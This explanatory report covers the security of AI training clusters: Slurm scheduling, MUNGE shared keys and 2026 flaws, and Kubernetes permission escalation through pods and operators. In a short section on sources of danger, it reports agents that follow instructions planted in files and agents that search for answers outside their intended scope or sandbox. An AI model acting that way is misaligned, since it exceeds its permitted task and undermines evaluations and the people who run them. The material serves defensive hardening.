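# Security of AI training clusters: schedulers, credentials and shared services

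## What a training cluster consists of and whose work it must keep apart

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to build and test AI models. Each computer, or *node*, usually has several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Fast networks connect the nodes so that hundreds or thousands of them can train one model together. Research teams and engineers share these machines, as do outside customers if a cloud company owns the cluster. *Agents*, which are AI models that run commands and use tools over many steps, increasingly use them too. A *job* is a program or set of programs that any of these users runs on the cluster. A *tenant* is a team, project or customer whose jobs and data must stay separate from everyone else's.

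*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters, one with 16,000 GPUs and one with 8,000, that together received more than 11,000 jobs a day, most of them small. These sizes are out of date, but the clusters' layout is still a good guide.

The usual names for the parts of a training cluster come from supercomputing, or high-performance computing (HPC). *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a system into four zones. Users enter through the access zone, run jobs in the computing zone and keep files in the data storage zone, while administrators run the system from the management zone.

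### One job, from submission to checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to train a language model on 512 GPUs, spread across 64 nodes with eight GPUs each. She starts at a *login node*, a machine that accepts users and is in the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. Her *identity* is the account that carries her permissions on the cluster. Her *credential* is the secret or signed statement she uses to prove that the account is hers, such as an SSH key (a long secret in a file on her laptop) together with a code from her phone.

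She submits a short script from the login node, specifying the number of GPUs, the software and the data she wants. The script goes to the *scheduler*, the software that accepts jobs, chooses machines for them and starts them. Meta's clusters use Slurm, which comes from supercomputing and has its own way of checking that the request is hers. Slurm ranks waiting jobs by factors such as their age and the project's allocation, limits each group to a quota of GPUs, and tries to pick nodes close together on the network. All 64 nodes have to start together, so the job waits until the scheduler can allocate them all.

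The scheduler is part of the *control plane*, the services that manage the cluster, as distinct from the machines that run the jobs. It needs high privileges because it starts programs in other users' names. Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over such a process may gain far more power than any one user has.

The *compute nodes*, the machines that run the job, now need software. The researcher may have packed hers into a container image, a bundle of a program and the libraries it depends on, which the nodes fetch from an image registry. Other packages come from a mirror, an internal copy of a public package collection. Registries and mirrors are *shared services*, meaning that jobs from several tenants use them. The NIST guide gives the example of rminer, a data-mining package with 150 dependencies, and a researcher who installs it is unlikely to have read them all.

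Training then uses two networks and, at Meta, three kinds of storage. A front-end Ethernet network carries the scheduler's instructions and the traffic to storage. The nodes use a faster back-end network to repeatedly exchange gradients, the numbers the training program uses to update the model's weights. The researcher's home directory and Python environment are on an ordinary shared file system, her training data come through a fast read-only cache, and large files can go to a separate object store.

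The job periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and anything else it needs to resume. Checkpoints are necessary because hardware fails often at this scale, and one broken part can leave all 64 nodes idle. Meta's clusters run health checks on each node every five minutes. When a serious check fails, the scheduler takes the node out of service and puts the job back in the queue under the same job number. The job then resumes from its last checkpoint.

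This may well happen at night with nobody at the keyboard, so the training program may run under a *service account*, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. Here the account would need to read one dataset and write to one checkpoint folder.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and evaluation

The researcher runs pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. On Meta's clusters a job could last at most seven days, and after two hours it could be interrupted to make room for another, so a run of several weeks was a chain of jobs. The run uses code written by the staff, plus that code's dependencies. It is sensitive mostly because it has access to the training data and the partly trained weights for weeks.

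In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This poses a different problem when the tasks involve programming, because some machine has to execute the commands the model writes. For each trial, *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, opens a fresh isolated environment, or *sandbox*, and sets up the task in it. The agent works on the code there, and a checker runs tests on the result. The record of the attempt and its score then go to the trainer, which updates the weights and sends them back to the servers that run the model.

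Sandboxes of this kind are created and discarded quickly. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. A single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and one unit of about 160 machines serves about 3 million a day. The median container in the paper's sample lasted 17.4 minutes. *Sandman* (2026) also reports millions of sandbox creations, on a shared installation of Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines.

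The model writes the code in these sandboxes just before it runs, so nobody reviews it first, and DeepSeek treats it as untrusted. A network divide separates the GPU servers from the sandboxes, and all requests between them go through a single gateway. The divide is a *trust boundary*, a line that a job should be able to cross only with explicit permission.

An evaluation measures a model without feeding the scores back into its weights. It uses much of the same machinery as RL, and on DeepSeek's platform both create sandboxes. But what needs protecting is partly different. An evaluation job may run close to reference answers and scoring programs, and if the model's code can access those, the result is worthless even if no data has left the cluster. Some evaluations are also security exercises in which the model is supposed to attack a practice target. In one such exercise at DeepSeek, the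 commands mistakenly ran inside the agent's own container and crashed its kernel, the core of the operating system.

### What one job can reach

The pretraining job has trust boundaries too. One surrounds its 64 nodes. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft that adapts general security rules to supercomputers, would let users access only the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. Another boundary separates the job's nodes from the management zone, which the draft reserves for administrators.

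Within these boundaries, the service account's permissions limit what the job can do. *Least privilege* means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. This job needs access to one dataset and one checkpoint folder for the weeks of the run. Permission to read the whole team's storage would be easier to set up, but it would enlarge the job's *reach*, which is everything an attacker who controlled the job could read, change or run. The job's reach would then include every model the team has in storage, rather than one model's checkpoints.

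An attacker can also reach more systems by using credentials left in files and settings. Moving from one compromised system to others in the same network is called *lateral movement*. From the compute node running the researcher's job, for example, an attacker could use a password found in a script to reach the registry where her team keeps its finished models. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes such paths from tests that he and his colleagues at IBM carried out for clients. Notebooks, the documents in which researchers write and run code, can contain credentials for other services, and so can the settings of machines that run training code. Artifact storage contains the weights, and the model registry shows which models performed best. These authorised tests by specialists show that the paths exist in real companies, but not how often criminals use them.

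Criminals recently breached Railway, a company that hosts software for developers. Railway is not a training cluster, but it too runs several customers' work on one machine. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, the attackers partly escaped the isolation around a build, the step that prepares a customer's code to run, and read files on the host machine, including a credential for internal systems. They used it to reach the company's task-management system, and through that system they obtained temporary cloud credentials. Those gave them access to a database of customers' encrypted secrets and the information for decrypting them. Railway says at most 100,000 customer workspaces were affected. The isolation flaw exposed some files on one machine, and the attackers used credentials to reach the rest.

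### Four sources of danger

An outsider who steals an account can do everything its owner may do. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant found that intruders who hijack companies' AI accounts most often get in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key or an active session token. Many of them want computing time. One made over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly a million dollars. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, by Gund and Maniath of Microsoft (2026), also links attacks on exposed AI systems to the theft of further credentials and to cryptomining, the use of other people's machines to earn cryptocurrency.

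A researcher's credential can also leak from a service she uses. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes 16 days of unauthorised activity at a service that gives customers access to virtual machines. The intrusion may have exposed the keys to those machines, though the investigation found no evidence of misuse. Most of this evidence comes from cloud services rather than training clusters, and it probably overrepresents the theft of computing time, because that shows up on a bill and the theft of a model's weights does not.

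An insider already has a real account, knows where the valuable checkpoints are and, if he is an administrator, may have *root*, the account with full control of a Linux machine. The obvious things to take would be weights, unpublished methods and confidential data. Insiders can also do harm by accident, and the 2024 NIST guide lists mishandled data and accidental misconfiguration among the threats. The later draft from Guo and colleagues calls for administrators to use a separate ordinary account for routine work, which limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen everyday credential.

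Malicious code in a dependency can enter a cluster without anyone logging in. The researcher's job fetches the package and runs it, so the code starts with the job's identity and permissions. It might search first for credentials, since those lead to other tenants' secrets, and then for weights and data within reach. Research software makes this harder to guard against than it might be in an office network, because users regularly rebuild their own programs and may pass them between teams. According to Guo and colleagues, routine cataloguing of known vulnerabilities has also not become standard practice for research software.

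The newest danger is an agent that starts with permissions somebody deliberately gave it and then exceeds its task. One way this can happen is that someone plants instructions in a file the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) analyse this case for supercomputers in *Attestation is All You Need* and stress how much access such an agent inherits from its user. If a user works on three projects, her agent can open the files of all three, even if she assigned it to only one. They built their attacks to test a defence, so the paper is evidence that such attacks are possible, not that they have happened in the field.

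An agent can also go beyond its task while trying to complete it, without anyone interfering. DeepSeek saw this in production, where agents searched for answers in places the task did not intend, both inside and outside the sandbox. Other agents did damage with ordinary commands. Such an agent does not seek money or secrets for their own sake, but it can end up in the same places as a thief, as in the July 2026 intrusion that Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes.

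In all four cases, the cluster's basic checks may show only a valid account taking a permitted action. Li and colleagues make this argument about hijacked agents, but it seems to apply equally to a stolen key or a poisoned package. This gives defenders a good reason to work on limiting how far any of the four could reach, which they can do without knowing which one will occur.

### Why clusters grew open inside

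Supercomputers were shared long before they were used to train language models, and their owners wanted them fast and fully occupied. In HPCwire's *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (2023), a member of the NIST group describes availability and computing power as at least as important as security. Users may also value security only as far as it doesn't noticeably slow their work, according to the 2024 guide. Meta's designers likewise put ease of use first, and ran jobs directly on the machines so that researchers would not have to deal with virtualisation, software that divides one computer into several.

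Most identity checks happen when a user logs in to the cluster. The 2025 draft requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, to enter the system, but not to connect from one node to another afterwards. Operators often let logins last indefinitely, because requiring a new one could interrupt a running job. Encrypting traffic between nodes may not be practical, and the draft allows private networks instead.

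Storage also relies on each node's operating system to enforce file permissions, so a rogue machine that can attach to the file system has complete control of the data. Depending on the configuration, root access on one compute node may amount to root access on all of them.

These choices are sensible when every user is a known colleague running code they wrote or chose. Li and colleagues, who want to replace much of this model, grant that it works reasonably well for people submitting batch jobs. Existing clusters only later had to run untrusted code. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes Isambard-AI, a British national cluster whose users now want sandboxes, isolated model hosting and a way to work on medical records. Its operators have tested Kubernetes alongside Slurm to meet these needs, and expect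 Slurm to keep running the largest jobs. But the cluster's fast network bypasses the operating system's usual network isolation, and Kubernetes' own network rules don't apply to it, so the team had to modify drivers and libraries to separate tenants on it.

Isolation was easier for DeepSeek in one respect, because its untrusted code runs on separate machines and doesn't need to run fast. About 90 per cent of its sandboxes use 5 per cent or less of the processor capacity they request, since they spend most of their time waiting for the model's next command. The 64 nodes of a pretraining run have no such spare capacity, and any control that slows the traffic between them slows the whole run.

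## Slurm: how a batch scheduler decides whose job it is running

When Slurm starts the researcher's training program on 64 nodes, it runs the program under her account on each one, although she has logged in only to the login node. Linux identifies her account by a user number (UID) and a group number (GID), and the shared storage uses the same numbers to decide which files she may open. The *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, therefore requires the numbers to match across the whole cluster. If somebody can make Slurm accept another user's number, their job can open that user's files.

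Slurm consists mainly of three daemons, programs that run continuously in the background. The controller, slurmctld, accepts jobs and chooses nodes. The accounting daemon, slurmdbd, records users, projects and limits in a database. The node daemon, slurmd, runs on every compute node and starts jobs there. SchedMD advises sites to run most of Slurm's daemons under an ordinary service account, but slurmd has to run as root.

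### From the submit command to a running program

The researcher submits her script with the command `sbatch`, which sends the controller a description of the job and a credential containing her UID and GID. The controller relies on the credential to identify her because it can't check directly who is using the login node. On most clusters the credential comes from MUNGE, a separate authentication program that runs on every machine, and the controller checks the credential with its own copy.

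SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* describes how the controller handles a job request. The controller first runs any job-submission plugins the site has installed, which may alter the request. It then checks that the researcher may use the options she chose, such as a particular queue. Finally, it either allocates nodes or queues the job, and either way it replies almost at once with a job number.

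The controller relies on slurmdbd to determine what the user is entitled to. The database links users to projects through records called associations. According to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for Slurm's main configuration file, a site can refuse every new job that has no matching association, and can limit the size and running time of jobs in the same way. The database also records who is an operator or administrator of Slurm itself, so a false entry could give somebody authority over other people's jobs even if every credential on the cluster were genuine. The controller and slurmdbd authenticate to each other with the same kind of credential that `sbatch` used.

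Once nodes are free, the first of them runs her script. The script contains a second command, `srun`, which starts the training program on all 64 nodes. To do this, `srun` requests a *job step*, a set of processes within the job, from the controller. The request must come from the same UID and GID as the job. The controller returns a signed credential listing the resources the step may use.

`srun` itself sends this credential to slurmd on the first node, which reduces the load on the controller. That slurmd checks the signature and forwards the request to the other nodes. The nodes therefore trust the controller and don't have to trust the researcher or her copy of `srun`. The signature shows that the controller approved the step and that nobody has changed its terms in transit.

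Each slurmd then checks that nobody has cancelled the job and starts a helper program, slurmstepd. The helper prepares the network, groups the step's processes so that Slurm can track them, and switches to the researcher's user ID before it starts her program. Until that switch, a program running as root handles a request that she partly wrote, so mistakes in this code are especially dangerous. When the job ends, slurmd stops any remaining processes and runs a clean-up script if the site has one.

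An intruder who took over slurmctld would not get root on the controller's machine if the site had followed SchedMD's advice. But every slurmd runs as root on its node and executes requests from the controller, so the intruder could probably still start programs as other users throughout the cluster.

### MUNGE and the key that every node holds

Chris Dunlap developed MUNGE at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for clusters where a user has already logged in to one machine and programs on other machines need reliable proof of who she is. When `sbatch` requests a credential, the local MUNGE daemon works out the UID and GID of the requesting process for itself, so the user can't claim someone else's.

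According to the MUNGE daemon's manual, the credential holds the UID, the GID and the time of its creation. It has a lifetime, can carry extra data, and can restrict which user or group may decode it. The daemon computes a message authentication code, a short value derived from the contents and a secret key, and then encrypts the result.

On the receiving machine, the MUNGE daemon makes four checks. It uses the authentication code to confirm that nobody has altered the credential's contents, then checks that the requesting program is allowed to decode the credential, that the credential has not expired, and that the daemon has not already decoded it. Each machine keeps its own list of decoded credentials, so a second machine will accept a copied one until it expires. The MUNGE overview suggests putting the destination's address in the extra data so that the credential is valid only on that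 machine.

MUNGE uses one symmetric key to make and check credentials, so every machine that can check a credential can also make one. With public-key signatures, a machine that holds only the public key can check signatures but can't make them. An intact MUNGE daemon writes only the true UID of the requesting process into a credential. But someone who has copied the key can bypass the daemon and make a credential with any UID, which every machine on the cluster will accept.

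In the standard set-up in SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, MUNGE also protects the job-step credential that nodes check before they start a program. Every machine that runs slurmctld, slurmdbd or slurmd needs the MUNGE key, as do the login nodes. Only MUNGE's own account should be able to read the key file, but root can read any file on a machine. According to SchedMD's administrator guide, if a site lets people submit jobs directly from their workstations, anyone with root on one of those workstations could read the key and run jobs as root on the cluster.

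The more machines hold the key, the more likely it is that at least one of them will be compromised. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 nodes hold the key and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of compromise over some period. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If only two machines held the key, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent.

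Real nodes usually run the same software, so a single flaw may let an attacker compromise them all. Compared with independent nodes at the same risk per node, this lowers the chance that at least one node is compromised but raises the chance that many are compromised together.

### The MUNGE flaw of February 2026

In February 2026, *CVE-2026-25506* (Dunlap, 2026) announced a memory error in the MUNGE daemon that let a local attacker without root access extract key material and then impersonate any user. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) The error affected versions 0.5 to 0.5.17, and version 0.5.18 fixed it. Titouan Lazard of the security company LEXFO found it during an audit, and Dunlap knew of no sign that anyone was exploiting it.

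"Local" means that the attacker must already be able to run a program on one of the machines. On a training cluster, every user can do this, and so can every package a job installs and every agent that runs commands inside a job. Tim Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, advised sites to treat the flaw as if it gave local users root in his notice to Slurm users, *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* (Wickberg, 2026).

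The flaw scored 7.7 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, which counts as "high". EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, rated it "critical" in *CRITICAL Risk MUNGE buffer overflow vulnerability* (2026) because it could let users gain privileges and because a working demonstration of the attack existed. EGI gave its sites until 1 April to patch the software, mitigate the flaw or remove MUNGE, and warned that those that failed to act risked suspension.

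Patching was easy. Administrators had to install the new package and restart the MUNGE daemon on every machine, but they didn't have to change Slurm. Several replied to Wickberg that they had done this on running clusters without disturbing jobs.

Checking whether a machine has the fix can be harder, because Linux distributors often add fixes to older versions. Debian's *CVE-2026-25506* lists fixed packages numbered 0.5.14 to 0.5.16, so an administrator who looked only for 0.5.18 would wrongly think them vulnerable. Other products can also contain copies of the software. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-25506* records a fix for one version of its Linux system on 18 February, but none for its AI Inference Server image until 12 May.

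Replacing the key is much more disruptive than patching. A daemon that still has the old key will reject credentials made with the new one, so the site has to stop MUNGE everywhere before switching keys. OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, warns in its security notice that this affects running jobs that need to authenticate. A job might be unable to start its next step, and a long training run might have to restart from its last checkpoint.

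Dunlap and OSG advised sites to schedule a maintenance period and replace their MUNGE keys after patching. But Wickberg recommended against replacement for sites that patched promptly, because Slurm has no safe way to change a MUNGE key while the cluster is running.

A patch prevents further leaks, but a key copied earlier still works. Wickberg's advice is reasonable if nobody knew of the flaw before the announcement. There is no evidence that anybody did, but that is weak reassurance, because a credential made with a stolen key passes the same checks as a genuine one and the theft might leave few traces. A site that patched late or has many outside users has more reason to replace the key. Paul Edmon, an administrator who replied to Wickberg, planned to do so during his site's next regular maintenance, when it would add little disruption.

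### Slurm's own flaws, sorted by boundary

Slurm's developers fixed another group of flaws in August 2026, this time in Slurm itself. They informed support customers on 19 August and gave them patches on request. The public announcement, Wickberg's *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9*, briefly describes the fixes for eight numbered flaws but gives no severity ratings. An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-43904, weakened a similar boundary.

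| Boundary | Flaw | What the fix corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Job to node | CVE-2026-65107 | Slurm skipped the credential check for some program libraries that jobs copy to their nodes, and an invalid file name could crash slurmd |
| Job to node | CVE-2026-65108 | An oversized plugin option in a job's settings could overflow slurmstepd's memory |
| Job to node | CVE-2026-65109 | slurmstepd could delete files outside a container's own directory when cleaning up |
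| Job to node | CVE-2026-65138 | Malformed messages could crash slurmd or make it read memory it should not |
| Job to node | CVE-2026-65168 | Invalid requests could crash slurmstepd |
| Job to controller | CVE-2026-65165 | A job step could list nodes that disagreed with its stated node count |
| User to accounting database | CVE-2026-65139 | Unsafe cluster names and identifiers could enter database queries |
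| Operator to administrator | CVE-2026-65140 | An operator could alter administrators' accounts |
| Coordinator to administrator | CVE-2025-43904 | A coordinator could promote a user to administrator |

The sorting is partly a judgement because Wickberg's announcement omits some details, such as who could send the malformed messages in CVE-2026-65138 and what an attacker could achieve with the unsafe database queries.

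Five of the nine flaws are at the boundary between a job and its node, where slurmd and slurmstepd handle users' requests as root. The announcement describes crashes, memory errors, a skipped check and deletions in the wrong place, but no case in which a job obtained root. If such a flaw did give a job root, the job could read the node's copy of the shared key, and the damage would extend to the whole cluster. Even a crash can interrupt an entire pretraining run.

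The last two flaws involve ranks within Slurm. SchedMD's *User Permissions* describes a coordinator as a trusted person, usually an account manager, who can add users to a project, change their limits and cancel their jobs. An operator's powers extend beyond one project and include managing reservations, which set nodes aside for particular users. An administrator can also change anything on the controller, just as root or Slurm's own account can. There may be many coordinators, since a large organisation might appoint one for every team.

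The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) gives CVE-2025-43904 a severity of only 4.2, partly because an attack would be complex, and reports no known exploitation. That score probably understates the risk for a cluster with dozens of coordinators. Versions 24.11.5, 24.05.8 and 23.11.11 fixed the flaw. Both this flaw and the operator flaw are recent errors that let someone with limited authority interfere with the highest rank, which is a good reason to limit the coordinator and operator roles to a few people and to check the list of administrators regularly.

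### Changing who holds the keys

Slurm has had its own replacement for MUNGE, a plugin named auth/slurm, since version 23.11. Clusters that used it were not affected by the February flaw. But the plugin also relies on one symmetric key that every Slurm daemon needs, so the 63 per cent in the illustration would be the same.

Its main advantage is that a site can change keys without stopping everything. Since version 24.05, administrators can list several keys in one file, mark one as the default and give the others expiry dates. They can introduce a new key while the daemons still accept the old one, and SchedMD says they then only need to reload the configuration. Canonical's *Key rotation* describes a packaged version of Slurm that lets administrators start the change with a single action.

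Switching an existing cluster from MUNGE to auth/slurm is disruptive. The site has to wait for all jobs to finish or stop them, shut down every Slurm daemon and change the configuration. Its login nodes then need an additional daemon. For this reason, Wickberg advised against switching as an emergency response to the MUNGE flaw. SchedMD's administrator guide still describes MUNGE as the default and recommended option. Even so, auth/slurm seems a good choice for a new cluster, because its keys are easier to change and there are no jobs to interrupt.

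An organisation with several clusters can also give each one its own key. Some organisations share one accounting database between clusters, and SchedMD's *slurm.conf(5)* allows the connection to slurmdbd to use a separately configured MUNGE daemon. If the 1,000 nodes in the illustration were ten clusters of 100, the chance that at least one key leaked would still be about 63 per cent, but each leaked key would give the thief 100 nodes instead of 1,000. The organisation would have more keys to store and replace, and an extra daemon to maintain.

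Signed web tokens reduce the number of key holders more. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* describes tokens that let a user or program send requests to the controller or the accounting daemon, for half an hour by default. Only those two daemons need the signing key, so the compute nodes cannot make tokens. A site can instead have an outside identity service sign tokens with a private key, and Slurm then needs only the public key to check them.

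The service that signs the tokens needs strong protection because, in SchedMD's words, "the power to create JWTs is the power of root on a cluster". Tokens don't work for interactive jobs with `srun`, and they cover only requests from users. After the controller accepts a job, Slurm uses MUNGE or auth/slurm for everything else, so a cluster with web tokens still has a shared key on every node.

A site can also encrypt the traffic between Slurm's daemons, which makes it harder for someone on the network to read or alter it. According to SchedMD's *TLS*, the controller and accounting daemon each need a certificate and private key, and every Slurm component needs a copy of the certificate authority (CA) certificate used to verify the others. The node daemons can have fixed certificates or obtain and renew them automatically. Encryption is a separate setting from authentication, and a stolen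 MUNGE key would still allow impersonation.

Certificates also add a new way for jobs to fail. In the mailing-list thread *How to make TLS and PMIx v4 work together?* (2025), Grigory Shamov of the University of Manitoba reported that multi-node jobs stopped working when he turned on encryption. They still ran when he started them by another method, and the error messages pointed to a certificate that the nodes didn't trust. This is one site's experience, but training clusters depend on multi-node jobs, so it would be wise to test them before turning on encryption everywhere.

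### Keeping users apart on the nodes

Slurm does not by itself prevent users from logging in to compute nodes they haven't been allocated. A user who did so could run programs outside the scheduler's limits, next to other people's jobs. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes a login module that admits users only to nodes where they have a running job. The module also places the login session inside that job, so the job's resource limits apply and Slurm can end the session when the job ends.

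The module needs certain Slurm settings in place before jobs start, and it conflicts with a standard Linux login component. It may also fail with multi-factor login, though this need not matter on clusters that follow NIST's draft and require multi-factor login only at the entrance. The module always admits root, so it can't stop an attacker who already has root's credentials.

Commercial Slurm products may leave the module unconfigured. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, does so in its Slurm product, where compute nodes have accepted direct logins by default since version 8.0. A partial set-up can also give administrators false confidence. Ratnasamy (2026), in *pam_slurm_adopt*, reported that his site had blocked logins by people without a running job, but a user's session could still exceed the job's memory allocation and continue after the job ended. An administrator should therefore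 test whether the module refuses a user who has no job on the node, whether a session obeys the job's limits, and whether the session ends when the job does.

Unless a site changes the default, any Slurm user can list everyone's jobs, including their names, owners and nodes. A job name might reveal an unannounced model, and an intruder could use the node list to find the largest training run. Slurm's PrivateData setting hides other people's jobs from ordinary users, but researchers can then no longer see for themselves why the queue is long, and staff will have to answer more questions. Hiding the list doesn't restrict access to anything else, and on a shared node ordinary Linux tools may still show other users' programs.

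Whole-node allocation is a stronger protection, because no other user's job can run on the same machine at the same time. It wastes no GPUs in the 64-node pretraining run, which uses all eight on every node, but a job that needs one GPU leaves the other seven idle. Most jobs on Meta's clusters were small, so requiring whole-node allocation for every job there would waste a lot of expensive hardware. A less wasteful arrangement reserves each node for one user at a time and lets several of that user's jobs share it. Neither arrangement removes what an earlier job may have left on the node or protects the shared key if a job obtains root.

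### Scripts that run as root around each job

Many sites have slurmd run a script before each job (a prolog) and another after it (an epilog). These scripts typically prepare a directory for the user and kill leftover processes. SchedMD also uses a pair of them to work around the conflict between its login module and the standard Linux component. Prologs and epilogs run as root on the compute nodes, and a user may be able to influence some of what they read, such as a job's name or files in her home directory.

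A review should confirm that only administrators can change the scripts and every program they call. The scripts should treat anything that comes from the user as untrusted data, and never execute a file from a directory the user can write to. The review should also check file permissions, because SchedMD warns that if the installation creates Slurm's directories with loose default permissions, everyone on the machine may be able to write to them. If the scripts are in such a directory, any user can change what root will run.

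The same review should cover Slurm's main configuration file, because it specifies which scripts to run. *Slurm configuration*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark, stresses that the file must be identical on all nodes and describes a set-up in which the nodes fetch it from the controller. In that set-up, anyone who can edit the controller's copy can choose what root runs across the cluster. Reviewing every change takes staff time and can delay urgent repairs, but these files are few and usually short, so the review is a much smaller burden than most of the other measures.

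## Kubernetes and Ray: what permission to start a job allows

On a Slurm cluster, most of the protection between users depends on identifying each user correctly, because the nodes run each program under its user's account number. On Kubernetes, a program's access to the cluster comes from a service account, which the person starting the program can often choose. Permission to start a job can therefore include access to passwords, data and machines that nobody meant to give that person.

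### From a request to a running pod

Suppose the researcher wants to fine-tune a model on eight GPUs of a Kubernetes cluster. Her program will run in a *pod*, the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts, made up of one or more containers that share storage and a network connection. Her team has a *namespace*, a named division of the cluster that holds the team's pods, passwords and settings. She describes the job in a short file and sends it to the *API server*, the program that receives every request to read or change the cluster's state.

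*KubeKeeper*, by Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis, describes three checks that the API server makes. The server first authenticates the user, then checks whether she may do what she asks, usually through role-based access control (RBAC). An RBAC rule pairs an action, such as "create" or "list", with a type of object, such as pods. Administrators can grant a set of rules in one namespace or across the whole cluster. The last check is *admission*, in which further programs examine the contents of the request. Some of these programs can change the request, for example by adding a missing setting, while others can only accept or refuse it. The API server then stores the job in the cluster's database.

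Nothing is running yet. A *controller*, a program that watches one type of object and changes the cluster to match it, finds the stored job and sends the API server a request to create a pod. The Kubernetes scheduler chooses a node, and the kubelet, the agent on that node, starts the containers. By default, the pod also receives a service account token, which programs in the pod can use to call the API server.

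Kubernetes clusters for machine learning usually have extra controllers. Kueue holds jobs until a team has enough quota, and Volcano can start all the pods of a large job together. KubeRay creates pods for Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. Run:ai, an NVIDIA product, lets researchers submit jobs through a web page and creates the Kubernetes objects for them.

With a controller of this kind, the researcher may not need permission to create pods. She creates a "RayCluster" object, and KubeRay creates pods from the template she put in it. This makes KubeRay the requester in the API server's admission checks for those pods. A rule that depends on the requester's identity would check KubeRay's instead of the researcher's, so the most important rules are those that check the pod's contents.

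### What a pod can ask for

Suppose the team's namespace also contains a password for the team's cloud storage and a service account that publishes finished models. Kubernetes keeps passwords and tokens in objects called *Secrets*. The researcher's role lets her create pods but not read Secrets, which looks sensible.

She can still get the password by starting a pod that opens it as a file. Rostamipoor and colleagues explain that Kubernetes lets a pod mount any Secret in its own namespace. She can also name the publishing account as the pod's service account, which lets her program do whatever that account may do. Anyone who can create an object that a controller turns into pods can do the same, as can anyone who steals a token with this permission.

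In practice, anyone who can start a pod in a namespace can reach every Secret and service account in it. This matters less if administrators divide the namespaces carefully, but many don't. Rostamipoor and colleagues reviewed 54 clusters and found that 88 per cent had at least one Secret in the default namespace, where Kubernetes puts objects if nobody specifies a namespace.

A user who starts a pod can also request access to the node it runs on. The pod's description can include a directory of the node's own files, or "privileged" mode, which removes most of the barriers between a container and the machine. Admission rules can block such requests, but someone has to turn the rules on. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* for Run:ai, jobs can mount directories from the node unless an administrator's policy forbids it. A job that runs as root and mounts certain directories may be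 able to read the tokens of every other pod on that node.

Linux divides root's powers into *capabilities*, which a container can hold separately, so there are many levels between an ordinary container and a privileged one. *KubeCap* (2026), which presents a method for reducing a container's capabilities, points out that Kubernetes has no fixed default set and leaves the choice to the software that runs the containers. The same job description may therefore give a program more power on one cluster than on another. *KubeCap* links the broadest capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, to a 2022 flaw that could let an attacker compromise a whole cluster.

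RBAC can't make these distinctions, because a rule that lets someone create pods covers both harmless and dangerous ones. *KubeFence* (2025) attributes this to RBAC being designed for rules that administrators write and review by hand, and argues that finer rules would become too complex for that. It also describes a flaw in Kubernetes versions before 1.9.4 that let a pod with an ordinary-looking storage setting reach sensitive directories on its node. Safe pods therefore have to be separated from unsafe ones at admission.

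### Why a namespace does not separate hostile tenants

A Kubernetes namespace only organises objects in the API server, as *KubeCap* notes, and has no effect on a program once it is running. The shared name makes it easy to expect the protection of a Linux namespace, which limits what a running program can see of its machine.

Pods from two namespaces can run on the same node under the same kernel, so a program that escapes its container may reach the other team's pods. Pods in different namespaces can normally connect to each other over the network unless an administrator adds rules to prevent it. All namespaces also depend on the same API server and database. Namespaces are useful when the tenants are colleagues, since they prevent accidents and let each team have its own quota. But a tenant who is trying to get out of their namespace has several ways to do so, and some of the easiest may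 be through the controllers.

### Controllers that work in every namespace

An *operator* is a controller that automates running a particular application, such as a database or, in KubeRay's case, Ray clusters. It often serves the whole Kubernetes cluster, so administrators give it permissions in every namespace. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies how a user with access to one namespace could misuse such an operator.

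In the paper's main example, a user creates an object in her own namespace, as RBAC allows, but one of its fields refers to a Secret in someone else's namespace. The API server accepts the object. The operator then uses its own wide permissions to fetch the Secret, without checking whether the user is allowed to read it. An operator with this fault is a *confused deputy*, a program that a user can induce to use permissions the user lacks. The attacker needs neither the operator's token nor access to the node it runs on. The fix is for the operator to refuse references to other namespaces, as Kubernetes' own guidance recommends for Secrets.

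Other operators have more permissions than they need. *Take Over the Whole Cluster* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of KubeVirt, which manages virtual machines inside Kubernetes. One of its components could list every Secret in the cluster, although it needed only a few from its own namespace. Another ran on every node and could change the settings of every other node. An attacker who controlled one node could have combined these permissions to become administrator of the cluster.

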